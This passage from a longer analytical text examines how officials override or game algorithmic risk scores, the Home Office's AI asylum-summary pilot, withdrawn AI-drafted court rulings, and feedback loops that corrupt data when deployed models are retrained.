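Officials often decide first and then choose what to do with the score. The Douglas County teams whose meetings Eiermann and colleagues transcribed never questioned a score that matched their judgment. When a score did not match, they usually looked for something wrong with it. They called middling scores "useless" because those scores did not clearly favor either decision.

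Some of the workers' objections were sound, such as the objection that the model did not take the new allegation into account. Others rested on a misunderstanding, as when several workers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, although the county's model did not use those records. Eiermann and colleagues found that the workers were content to consult the tool and did not oppose it on principle. But people who look for faults only in the scores they dislike will explain away some correct warnings and miss any mistake they share with the model.

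Judges can override risk scores openly in court. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts and watched some hearings. Many hearings opened with a statement that a validated risk assessment guided the judge's decisions. When the score was inconvenient, judges would give their own view of the case "despite the" risk score. One judge, whom Esthappan calls Garcia, dismissed the high score of a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack because it was based on a long criminal history. She also detained a man with a low score because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine, which the score did not reflect.

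Both of Garcia's overrides might be good uses of private information. Another judge admitted that when a victim wanted a defendant locked up and he disagreed, he sometimes cited the score to justify his decision. Some judges also relied on scores they doubted when they had no time to read the file. In a national survey that Esthappan cites, 63 percent of judges said they always or often agreed with risk scores, but 79 percent said their decisions were always or often consistent with them. So at least 16 percent often acted in line with scores they did not often agree with.

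Esthappan concludes that judges used scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. Judges have a political incentive to do this, because lenient mistakes are the ones that tend to cause scandals. But the judge who cited scores to victims used them to defend leniency, and if Albright is right about blame, so did some Kentucky judges. The interviews show how judges describe their habits but don't measure how often each habit changed a decision.

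Resistance can also shift to actions that the log does not record. The sociologists Brayne and Christin did fieldwork in police departments and criminal courts. According to Esthappan's summary of their work, judges in one court effectively ignored the scores because they saw them as a way to supervise judges and strip them of professional skill. Elsewhere, court officers adjusted the information they entered until the tool gave a result closer to their own opinion.

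An officer who does this exercises as much discretion as a judge who overrides, but earlier and without having to explain it. The recommendation the judge receives already reflects the officer's opinion. If she follows it, the log records that she agreed with the algorithm, when in fact she agreed with the officer. A court that disciplines its staff for overriding too often may therefore raise its adherence rate but make the answers on its forms less accurate.

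## When the machine writes the summary or the draft

Some institutions now give reviewers text instead of a number. A *language model*, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can shorten a long file to a page or two, or draft the letter announcing a decision. The reviewer reads the text, changes it if she likes, and signs.

This makes it hard to define an override. If a tool recommends detention and the judge releases the defendant, the log records an override. A summary usually recommends nothing, so she has nothing to reject and nobody can calculate an adherence rate. The summary can still sway her through its wording and the facts it omits.

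Omissions are especially hard to notice. A social worker who thinks a score of 15 is too high can object as soon as she sees it, but she can't object when a summary leaves out a fact she has never come across. To find that fact she would have to read the original file, and the summary is meant to shorten that reading.

An official who writes her own reasons sometimes discovers that she can't justify the conclusion she had in mind. If she edits a machine's draft instead, every sentence she leaves unchanged becomes one of her official reasons, including any that never occurred to her. A court that later reads the letter can't tell which reasons she thought about, much as it can't tell from eCAT's standard document which arguments a disability examiner considered.

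### The asylum pilot

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, decides asylum claims. An official interviews the applicant, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes trials of two tools meant to reduce officials' reading. Asylum Case Summarisation summarises the transcript. Asylum Policy Search is a chatbot that finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in applicants' home countries. Both use OpenAI's GPT-4o model, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a critical briefing for Parliament from SOAS University of London and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights.

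The department compared officials who had a tool with officials who did not.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 in a second phase | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| References to the source | No | Yes |
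| Survey replies used | 26 | 39 |
| Respondents who would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

The 23 minutes saved were 32 percent of the total, so going through a transcript took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. Officials logged their own cases, and the department chose offices that were available rather than representative. Some officials said they saved little time because the summary didn't show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple.

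Technical specialists checked each summary for accuracy before any official saw it. They withdrew the 9 percent that were inaccurate or lacked information, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. Withdrawing them was a sensible precaution with real asylum claims, but it means we can't learn from the pilot how often officials would have noticed a faulty summary.

Reviewers examined a sample of decisions and found that a similar proportion were sound with and without summaries. This result, too, applies only to summaries that had passed the check, and the evaluation doesn't give the sample size. All 11 officials interviewed about the summaries denied that these had influenced their decisions. They may be right, but officials who had missed a fact because of a summary would not know they had missed it.

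Alsherif and Deen write that 23 percent of caseworkers lacked full confidence in the outputs, which is about six of the 26 people who replied to the survey. The 9 percent figure is more worrying because it came from specialists who looked at every summary.

The 23 minutes also don't include the time specialists spend on these checks. If a specialist has to read the transcript to find what a summary left out, and reads about as fast as the officials, each check takes longer than the official saves. The department would then save time only if it left some summaries unchecked.

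### After the pilot

The summary tool went into operation on 27 April 2026. An MP had asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. In *Asylum*, the responsible minister, Norris (2026), answered that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim and that the department regularly checks the quality of interviews and decisions. Arrangements for feedback on the summaries were still "being set out". He didn't mention specialists checking each summary in advance.

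Alsherif and Deen object that caseworkers aren't required to check the tools' output against the source. This is compatible with what Norris told Parliament, since an official can read a transcript and, days later, its summary without comparing them. If officials read everything, a bad summary should do limited harm, and summaries save time mainly by refreshing their memory, as users in the pilot described. Summaries will save more time if officials begin to skip pages, but omissions will then matter more.

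The quality checks are unlikely to catch many faulty summaries. *An inspection of asylum casework*, by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, reports that the department aims to sample 2 percent of decisions (Tuckett, 2026). If 1,000 cases came with summaries and 9 percent of the summaries were still faulty, a random sample of 20 decisions would include about two of the 90 affected cases. The checker would have to go back to the transcripts to see what was wrong with those summaries.

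Officials also work under conditions that discourage slow reading. In Tuckett's survey in the summer of 2025, 211 of 252 decision-makers said that senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output, and five said quality. The department had just raised its productivity targets, and staff typically left after about 11 months. Inspectors found that some officials had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters, although managers said they had dealt with these cases. The department can at least test an approved tool, which it can't do with text that an official pastes in from elsewhere. In March 2026 Norris told Parliament that an assistant for writing asylum letters was in development.

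The applicant is best placed to spot a missing fact, because she knows what she said. But Alsherif and Deen report that the department doesn't tell applicants about the tools, and that applicants can't see or correct the summaries of their own interviews. The department has also refused to publish the *prompt*, the model's written instructions for summarising. A prompt is like a cut-off in that somebody writes it once and it affects every case. An instruction to focus on events in the home country, for instance, might lead the model to leave out what happened on the journey.

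A legal opinion that the Open Rights Group published in March 2026 stresses that both tools "create new text", according to EIN, an immigration-law information service. An index would instead have sent the official to the applicant's own words. The Home Office replies that trained specialists make the decisions, and it plans to publish updated results, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, which relays a Guardian article. The most useful new figure would be the share of faulty summaries that officials corrected for themselves.

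### Two withdrawn rulings

Drafts can also contain false statements. On 30 June 2025 Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey issued an opinion in a lawsuit by shareholders of CorMedix, a drug company. The opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and attributed invented quotations to court opinions and to the defendants, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. A defence lawyer pointed out the errors on 22 July, and the judge withdrew the opinion the next day.

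Neals (2025) explained in a letter to the courts' administrative office that a law-school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the rules of both his chambers and the law school. Drafts normally went through several levels of review, including a citation check by software, but somebody had placed this early draft on the public docket by mistake.

A nearly identical mistake occurred in Mississippi that July. Wingate (2025), also a federal judge, wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft a temporary restraining order, and that the court had posted the draft without the final review. He called this "a lapse in human oversight". The state's attorney general pointed out the errors two days after the order appeared, and Wingate replaced it a day later. The ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*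 reports that the attorney general then asked him to explain the errors and put the original back on the docket. Wingate declined to restore it because he did not want anyone to cite it in future cases.

If the judges' accounts are right, the rulings show how easily a draft can pass for a finished ruling. A person's early draft often has gaps and notes in the margin, while a language model can produce polished paragraphs at the first attempt, which may make it easier to post a draft by mistake. By the same accounts, the reviewers never checked the drafts, so we can learn little from the rulings about whether a careful reader would notice an invented quotation. Neither judge says in his letter whether he had read the draft himself.

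The New Jersey errors stood uncorrected for three weeks, long enough for shareholders in a related case to cite the opinion as persuasive precedent, according to Above the Law's *Federal judge pulls opinion with fake quotes* (2025). They were found because the ruling was public, the quotations could be checked, and the losing side had lawyers with a reason to check them. None of these conditions holds for a summary that an asylum applicant never sees.

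Neals has since put in writing his ban on using AI for drafting and research. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft and attach a printed copy of each case it cites. This should expose an invented case, but it will do less to catch a relevant case the draft omits, because the printed copies cover only the cases cited.

### Whether people check a fluent answer

Experiments can show what people do when a plausible text is wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a puzzle of this type, for example, a notebook and a pen cost £2.20 together, and the notebook costs £2 more than the pen. Asked the price of the pen, many people think of 20p, but the answer is 10p.

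The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people, of whom 121 were randomly assigned to work alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, each with a short explanation. People working alone solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0 percent when it was set to be right and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8 percent of the time.

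Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, by which they mean adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from automation bias, which concerns particular errors, because they think people stop deliberating altogether. The data record people's answers but not how hard they thought, so some may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing.

The 79.8 percent also overstates how many answers the chatbot changed from right to wrong, just as an adherence rate can overstate a tool's influence. Access to the faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points. If it made no difference on puzzles where people ignored it, the whole drop came from the 52.8 percent where they consulted it, and accuracy on those fell by about 27 points. So for every 100 puzzles on which people consulted the faulty chatbot, they adopted its answer on about 80 but got only about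 27 fewer right. On most of the other puzzles where they adopted its answer, they would have been wrong anyway, often by choosing the same tempting answer.

On average, the chatbot helped. If it was wrong half the time, people with the chatbot solved about 51 percent of the puzzles, compared with 46 percent for those working alone. By the same calculation, it would have done harm overall only if it was wrong on more than about 64 percent of puzzles, assuming people kept trusting it as much. But people with the chatbot were more confident in their answers, by 11.7 points on a 100-point scale, and their confidence didn't fall significantly when more of its answers were wrong.

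Two further experiments tested whether circumstances change this. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes one with 485 people, half of whom had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. In the other, participants could earn money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. Shaw and Nave report that incentives and feedback may weaken the effect, but a faulty chatbot still reduced accuracy in both experiments.

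Unlike the participants in these laboratory puzzles, an asylum official has training, a legal duty to read the evidence, and a person's safety to think about. But she may need an hour with a transcript to check the machine's work, while a participant could check the chatbot with a minute's arithmetic. She also gets less feedback than the participants in the last experiment did. Tuckett found that since the Home Office changed its case system, it had been unable to give decision-making units data on the outcomes of appeals against their decisions, though some units had found local workarounds.

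### What officials do with the time they save

The case for summaries is that people overlook things too. A tired official on page 38 of a transcript may read something too quickly, and a summary may remind her of it. Errors were common in asylum work before the summary tool came into use. Tuckett's inspectors calculated that 54 percent of sampled decisions in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory (the Home Office's own figure was 62 percent), and they found officials assessing relevant facts poorly. We should therefore compare the 9 percent of faulty summaries with how often officials miss something when they have only the transcript, which nobody measured in the pilot.

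The department could measure the effect of summaries using old files in which the decisive fact is known. It could give some officials only the transcript, others the transcript with a good summary, and others the transcript with a summary that omits the fact, then count how many in each group mention the fact in their reasons.

Twenty-three minutes is enough to reread the pages a claim depends on, or to look up a doubtful point in the country notes. Whether officials use the time that way depends on their managers. If managers raise the target from, say, three cases to four because each takes less time, officials have no more time for the difficult pages than before.

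References would help her use the time well. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, notably when checking them is easier than doing the task unaided. A page number beside each statement would let her check the summary's contents quickly, but it would not help her find what is missing.

Immigration judges, who hear appeals against the Home Office's refusals, have begun to use similar help. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that judges facing a backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals have had training on a restricted version of Copilot. It can summarise the parties' evidence and list the issues in dispute, and judges can use the list to fill in a decision template. Judges must not use Copilot to analyse evidence, but if its list omits an issue, the decision may omit it too.

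Judges can also use the tool after writing a decision, to look for points in the evidence that they failed to address. This order seems better because the judge has already formed a view by then. The check works only if the tool compares the decision with the evidence itself, because a comparison with an earlier summary could not reveal anything the summary had left out.

### One fact out of forty

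Suppose an asylum interview contains 40 facts relevant to the claim. The applicant says the police detained her twice after demonstrations and later came to her parents' house to arrest her. A week after that, she flew out of the country on her own passport. On page 31 of the transcript, she adds that her uncle bribed a border officer to let her through. A model reduces the 40 facts to 12. Everything in its summary is true, and it includes the detentions, the police visit and the passport, but it leaves out the bribe.

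The official read the transcript quickly three days ago and now works from the summary. She reasons that a woman wanted by the police could hardly have left through an airport under her own name, and refuses the claim. If the summary had mentioned the bribe, she would have believed the applicant and granted asylum.

The official had the authority to decide and had the transcript, and she could have turned to page 31. Yet if we change only the summary and keep her views, care and workload the same, the result changes. By the test that researchers apply to scores, the model's selection of facts determined the outcome, although the model recommended nothing. The person who wrote the prompt may also have contributed, if the prompt asked for events in the home country and the model treated the airport as part of the journey. The refusal letter names only the official, and an auditor who read it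 alongside the summary would find no mistake.

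## How human decisions shape the algorithm

Officials also influence the tools they consult. Their past decisions often supply the outcome that a tool is trained to predict. They fill in the forms it scores and change its rules, and what they do after reading a score becomes data for its next version.

### When the target is an official's decision

Colorado's child-protection model and the university's admissions models both learned to predict officials' decisions. The child-protection agency wants to know how likely a child is to be seriously harmed, given the information about the case, but its model uses that information to estimate how likely officials are to remove the child from home.

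Suppose two districts each have 1,000 reported children, 50 of whom are in serious danger. In the north, officials remove 40 of those 50 and another 20 who would have been safe at home. In the south, where foster homes are scarce, they remove 25 of the 50 and 5 others. A model trained on these removals, with district as an input, will give northern children an average risk of 6 percent and southern children 3 percent, although equal numbers are in danger. More data would only make these two numbers more precise. Testing would not expose the problem either, because the developers would compare the predictions with later removals, which follow the same pattern.

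Training a model on human decisions has some advantages. Social workers hear the allegation and meet the family, so their decisions contain some information that the records lack. Training on many officials' decisions also averages out their individual moods. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes using experts' decisions to fill in missing outcomes where the experts reliably agree. This is sensible if the experts agree because they know something, but they may instead share a prejudice. In admissions there is no independent fact about who deserves a place, so past decisions may be the best target available. However, a model trained on last year's decisions will also reproduce the preferences behind them.

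Even when the target is a real outcome, officials determine whose outcomes are recorded. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a lender whose data cover only the loans it approved. This is the selective labels problem again, here in the training data. Suppose loan officers reject most self-employed applicants, approving only those whose accounts look excellent, and the bank's data leave out the accounts. If 3 percent of the self-employed borrowers default, compared with 5 percent of employees, a model trained on these data will rate self-employed applicants as safer and recommend loans for the people the officers had good reason to refuse.

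Where officials look for a problem also affects where the data show one. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes a mathematical model of policing by Ensign and colleagues. In the model, a police force sends patrols to each area in proportion to the crimes that earlier patrols discovered there. If one area has even slightly more crime than another, it eventually gets all the patrols.

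### Staff who fill in the form

In Virginia, a pretrial officer interviews the defendant in jail and answers a set of questions about him. Each answer adds points, the points give a risk level, and a table combines the risk level with the type of charge to produce a recommendation. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around American pretrial services, 48 of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions.

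She found that officers interpreted apparently simple questions differently. One told her that a defendant counts as employed if he works 20 hours a week, whether or not he pays tax on his earnings. A colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and didn't count odd jobs. A man who does 25 hours of odd jobs a week could therefore be recorded as employed or unemployed, depending on who interviews him. Officers also disagreed about how to establish a history of drug abuse. One looked for convictions, counselling or failed tests, while another relied on what defendants told her.

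Some officers change answers on purpose. One officer told Riley that when a defendant is close to the line between a recommendation to release and one to detain, "I will go back and play with it". The officer changes the answer about employment or drugs to see whether the recommendation changes, and keeps the new answer if it seems legitimate. The officer said this usually makes no difference.

Virginia allows officers to override the recommendation openly, but they must justify each override in writing. Under state guidelines, they should not override more than 15 percent of recommendations. Some officers avoid the limit by describing "mitigating" or "aggravating" circumstances in the report without recording an override.

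Other defendants never get a score. Pretrial officers suspected that jail staff sometimes avoided the trouble of arranging an interview by reporting that the defendant had declined it. A public defender said that courts hold a missing score against her clients if a note describes them as uncooperative.

Kentucky has removed much of the variation in scoring by calculating scores in state-run call centres, with a tool that needs no interview. But its pretrial officers still write reports on defendants' finances, past conduct and drug use, and can use them to persuade a judge to depart from the recommendation. Standardising the scoring form may therefore only shift discretion to these later reports.

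Interviews can't measure how often officers adjust an answer, but an example shows how inconsistent answers affect a tool when someone refits it. Suppose half of all defendants are employed, and that 10 percent of employed and 20 percent of unemployed defendants miss court. If officers put a quarter of each group in the wrong category, the records will show rates of 12.5 and 17.5 percent. The gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 5, and the next model will give employment about half the weight it should have.

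When a cut-off score determines who gets a benefit, the distribution of scores can indicate roughly how common manipulation is. Colombia calculated poverty scores from a household survey called SISBEN, and families below a cut-off qualified for social programmes. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that scores began to bunch just below the cut-off at about the time local officials received the formula. The bunching was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. The number of families should change gradually from one score to the next, so a sudden excess just below the cut-off is hard to explain unless someone adjusted the answers. The distribution does not show which families benefited, or whether they were poor by any reasonable standard.

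### Changing the tool to fit the practice

When staff often reject a tool's recommendations, an agency can try to change how they decide, but changing the tool may be easier. If Kentucky's legislature had given up on changing what judges did and lowered its cut-off from 14 to about 4 to match their earlier practice, the adherence rate would probably have risen without any judge deciding a case differently.

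Changes of this kind can be improvements. If judges keep overriding a tool because it ignores that a defendant cares for a disabled relative, the developers can add a question about caregiving. But someone needs to check that the overrides were right before they are built into the tool. Otherwise the agency may turn a bad habit into a recommendation, and officials who had resisted the habit will have to explain why they depart from it.

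The American immigration agency's detention tool lost its option to recommend release, and Talbert cites an estimate that releases halved. If the estimate is right, the agency more likely used the tool to change what officers did, or tightened its policy in other ways at the same time, than changed the tool to fit existing practice. If officers had already been rejecting nearly all the recommendations to release, removing them should have changed little. The agency can no longer tell from its records how often officers detain someone whom the old version would have released, because the tool no longer recommends release.

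Smaller changes can happen without a decision by the agency that owns the tool. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American pretrial tool, uses earlier violent convictions to calculate its scores. Local criminal codes don't divide neatly into violent and non-violent offences, and Riley found that somebody in the state or county has to list which ones count as violent. One pretrial manager complained that her state had told each jurisdiction to use the software's fields however made most sense to it. As a result, two counties using the same published formula can give the same person different scores.

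### Retraining on the tool's own mistakes

Developers usually update a model because the world changes, and they train the new version on recent cases. By then, officials have made decisions in those cases with the old version's output in front of them. Suppose that 10 percent of cases are truly harmful and that the tool wrongly flags 20 percent of the harmless ones. Reviewers recognise half of these false alarms, but record the other half as true. An investigator who has seen a high score might, for instance, interpret an untidy kitchen as neglect. Let p be the true prevalence, f the false positive rate and a the probability that a reviewer records a false alarm as true. If reviewers also record every truly harmful case, the recorded prevalence is

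p + (1 − p) × f × a = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.19

Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases are harmful. The tool flags 180 of the 900 harmless cases, and reviewers wrongly confirm 90 of those as harmful. The next model is then trained on 190 cases labeled harmful, the 100 that are and the 90 that aren't, so nearly half the labels are wrong. It will overestimate how common harm is and treat the features that led to those errors as signs of harm.

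| Probability that reviewers confirm a false alarm (a) | Recorded prevalence | Share of recorded harm that is false | False positive rate according to the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| 25% | 14.5% | 31% | 16% |
| 50% | 19% | 47% | 11% |
| 75% | 23.5% | 57% | 6% |
| 100% | 28% | 64% | 0% |

As a rises, the data get worse but the tool appears to improve. When a is 50 percent, the tool flagged only 90 of the 810 cases recorded as harmless, so an auditor would calculate a false positive rate of 11 percent instead of 20. If reviewers confirmed every flag, the tool would appear to raise no false alarms.

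The damage can grow with further updates. Suppose 1,000 similar cases arrive each year, and the developers train each model on the latest year's records alone. They also reset the cut-off so that the model flags 20 percent of the cases recorded as harmless, which allows 162 of the 810. The kinds of people whom the old model wrongly flagged now have a recorded risk of 50 percent, so the new model flags all 180 of them again. Only 90 of them count as harmless in the records, which leaves room for 72 more. The new model flags 252 of the 900 harmless people, or 28 percent. If f_t is the true false positive rate in one year, the rate in the next is

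f_t+1 = a × f_t + f × (1 − a × f_t)

If reviewers miss half of the model's errors, the share of people flagged rises from 20 to 28 to 31 percent over successive models and levels off at a third. If they miss all of the errors, it rises from 20 to 36 to 49 percent and keeps going until the model flags everyone. This assumes that each model can recognise the kinds of case that the last one flagged, which real models do only imperfectly. But it shows why reviewers who catch even half of the errors can keep the share from climbing that far.

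Hospital records can be accurate and still mislead a model trained on them. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors may give him palliative care instead of treatment, and he dies. This is a *self-fulfilling prediction*, one that brings about the outcome it predicts because people act on it. The next model then learns from his record that patients like him die, even though he would have lived with treatment.

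Adam and colleagues (2020) simulated this with records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, where roughly 10 percent of patients died. Their model started with a false positive rate of 20 percent. Whenever it wrongly predicted death and the simulated doctor trusted it, they changed the recorded outcome to death. When doctors trusted the model completely, its false positive rate kept rising as the researchers updated it. The rate rose much more slowly when doctors trusted the model less. A model left without updates did worse than one updated with clean data but better than one updated with the altered records, so neither updating a model nor leaving it alone is always safe.

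They also found that the *AUC*, a popular measure of accuracy, can fail to reflect the damage. It is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen one who survived. In one of their experiments, the AUC stayed stable while false alarms rose, because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order but flagged more of them.

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, by Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), calls the process *error amplification*. The model's errors corrupt later labels, and updates reinforce them until the model is predicting its own output. When errors were common, complicated models degraded more than simple ones because they fit wrong labels better. Frequent updates did little extra harm if the developers kept the old data, but much more if they discarded it. A separate study by Bilionis, Berrios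 and colleagues (2026), *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, also supports keeping old data. It found that models for young people with diabetes were less stable, and treated groups less equally, when retrained only on the latest batch.

In the 2022 study, Adam and colleagues started from a false positive rate of 20 percent and compared two ways of halving the number of errors that reached the records. Correcting a random half of the errors, as reviewers might, preserved the model's performance better than raising the cut-off until the model made half as many. A higher cut-off removes only borderline errors, while random correction also removes some confident ones. Real reviewers probably find borderline errors easier to catch, so they may help less than random correction did.

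Both studies are simulations, and the 2022 one mostly assumes that every error becomes a label. Evidence from working systems is scarce. Adam and colleagues cite an after-the-fact analysis of the property website Zillow, whose price estimates seem to have amplified errors in house prices. A hospital also can't detect the problem through the common precaution of running a model silently before launch, because doctors can't act on predictions they don't see.

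### When a warning prevents the harm

A useful warning distorts the records in the opposite direction. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without help. A warning tool flags 80 of them, along with 180 patients who would have been fine, and doctors act in time to prevent 40 of the 80 deteriorations. The hospital then records 60 deteriorations instead of 100. Because doctors prevented those 40, the share of alarms followed by harm falls from 31 percent (80 of 260) to 15 percent (40 of 260), which makes the tool look half as good.

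A model retrained on records of patients whose danger signs prompted successful treatment underestimates how dangerous those signs are. It gives similar patients lower scores, doctors stop intervening, and the patients deteriorate again. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2021) analyses the general problem. A new score fitted while an old one is guiding treatment estimates the risk that remains with the old score in use. Replacing the old score removes the interventions it prompted, so the new score's predictions are no longer correct.

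Ordinary care had the same effect before anyone used machine learning. Adam and colleagues mention a well-known model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma. The usual explanation is that doctors treat these patients more intensively because they know asthma is dangerous. *The early warning paradox* (Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) uses data from King's College Hospital in London to argue that a hospital's existing warning system can similarly distort the evaluation of a new model.

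Both distortions can occur at once and hide each other. If doctors save 40 patients, and needless interventions harm 40 patients the tool wrongly flagged, the hospital still records 100 cases of harm. The total looks normal, although 40 of the labels are missing and 40 others would not exist without the tool.

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues used records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems to simulate the effect of successful warnings. In one experiment, a model predicted deaths in intensive care, and they changed some correctly predicted deaths to survivals, as if doctors had prevented them. They set the model to catch 90 percent of deaths. When the simulated doctors prevented 5 percent of the predicted deaths, one round of retraining raised the false positive rate from 56 to 73 percent. Averaged over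 all rounds, it rose from 40 to 52 percent.

The simulation's design may partly explain why so few prevented deaths did so much damage. In the simulation, staff also paid less attention to patients whom the model correctly called safe, and 1 percent of those patients died as a result. If about a tenth of patients die, this neglect changes roughly as many labels as the prevented deaths do. Raising the share of prevented deaths from 5 to 50 percent increased the average false positive rate only from 52 to 59 percent, which also suggests that something besides prevention contributed to the damage. However, Vaid and colleagues report that retraining impaired the model even with no neglect.

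A successful tool can also spoil the data used to train another. In another simulation, doctors used a model to prevent kidney injuries, and the researchers then trained a new model to predict deaths. Of the 1,074 deaths in its training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. When half of the kidney model's correct warnings prevented an injury, 185 of those deaths were averted, and the new model's false positive rate rose from 37 to 46 percent. The new model's developers might never learn why, since they may not know that the kidney model exists.

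The best evidence from a deployed tool comes from CHARTwatch, which has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since October 2020. In *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024), Unity Health Toronto, the network that runs the hospital, credits the tool with a 26 percent fall in unexpected deaths. If the tool does prevent deaths, retraining it could be harmful. To find out how harmful, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) followed 100 consecutive alerts in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*. Clinicians had already expected the deterioration in 36 cases, agreed with the alert in 30 and disagreed in 34. Those who agreed were more likely to act.

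The researchers then simulated retraining with several assumed success rates. The rate closest to what they had observed was 10 percent, meaning that one alert in ten saves the patient. Each retraining lowered the AUC by less than 2 percent, though the losses added up. This is reassuring compared with the earlier simulations, and it is based on how real clinicians responded. But the AUC may be the wrong measure for deciding whether to retrain. In the kidney simulation it fell by at most 4 percent, while the share of safe patients for whom the model correctly raised no alert fell by about 15 percent. A hospital would also want to know how many more false alarms its nurses would have to answer.

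### Performative prediction

*Performative prediction* is the general name for predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to forecast. Self-fulfilling predictions are one form. A *self-negating* prediction leads people to prevent what it predicts, as a successful hospital warning does. Fybish and Susnjak attribute the term to Perdomo and colleagues, who measured a model's error on the data that its own use produces. They defined the *performative risk* as

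PR(θ) = E_{z ~ D(θ)} [ℓ(z; θ)]

In ordinary machine learning, the distribution of cases does not depend on the model, so developers can collect data, fit the model and expect similar data afterwards. When people's use of the model does affect which cases arise, fitting the model changes the data it should fit. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a repeated cycle in which developers optimise a model, its use shifts the data, and they have to optimise it again.

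A low performative risk is not always desirable. A bank might charge an applicant a high interest rate because its model predicts that he will default. If the higher payments then cause him to default, the prediction counts as accurate. A hospital could make its model very accurate by withdrawing treatment from everyone predicted to die. By the same measure, if a warning system saved every patient it flagged, all its warnings would count as errors. Developers who want good outcomes therefore need to estimate what would happen with and without an intervention, and choose whichever is better. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) reports a simulation in which the same model produced very different outcomes when it was used to pursue a particular result instead of to maximise accuracy.

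### Keeping the training data usable

The least controversial remedy is to log what the reviewer saw and what she did in response. Without a log, nobody can distinguish a patient who was never in danger from one whom the alert saved. Vaid and colleagues strongly recommend recording how and when staff act on predictions, but concede that hospitals may have to stop using their models until they have software that can record this. A pretrial agency would also need to keep earlier versions of each form, since there is otherwise no record that an officer changed an answer.

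Developers could use the log to give the next model an extra input that records what the old model predicted or whether anyone acted on that prediction. In *Actions Have Consequences*, adding the old model's prediction greatly improved accuracy in some simulated cases. But in the hospital simulations, models tended to rely too much on the extra input and then did worse on new patients.

A log also can't record what the reviewer would have thought without the score. Adam and colleagues suggest recording clinicians' opinions just before and just after they see a prediction, but only for a random sample of patients, because doing this for every patient would disrupt clinicians' work. Developers could then exclude cases in which the prediction looks unreliable from the training data. We have seen that asking for an opinion first can change how people use a tool, but that may be acceptable when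 the aim is to collect training data.

Holding out cases gives cleaner data, because the institution hides the score for a random sample and the tool cannot influence what happens to those cases. In the hospital example, the tool saves 40 of every 1,000 patients. If the hospital treated 10,000 patients and hid the alerts for 5 percent of them, it would get 500 clean records, including about 50 deteriorations. About 20 of those would be patients whom an alert would have saved. Few hospitals that believed in the tool would accept such serious harm for a fairly small dataset.

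The dilemma is hard to avoid, because the more a tool helps people, the more it distorts the records and the harder it is to justify withholding it. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) finds a fundamental trade-off of this kind between changing the world and learning from it. Holding out cases is easier to defend while nobody knows whether a tool works, or when a mistake would do little harm. DWP already adds other requests for advances to those its model refers. But even a perfect holdout leaves some problems. If a model predicts removals, its records still show what officials did, and if officials screen a family out, nobody observes what an investigation would have found.

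Developers can instead remove the outcomes that the tool may have influenced. In both studies by Adam and colleagues, dropping every case that the model had flagged worked best. Dropping only the wrong labels would waste less data, but these are hard to find. On credit data, none of the three methods that Adam and colleagues tried for finding labels corrupted by the model did better than chance. The success of dropping all flagged cases also calls for some caution, because in the 2020 study this improved the AUC even when there was no feedback to correct. In the simulations by Vaid and colleagues, the remedies did not fully restore performance, and they did not repair the loss in specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag.

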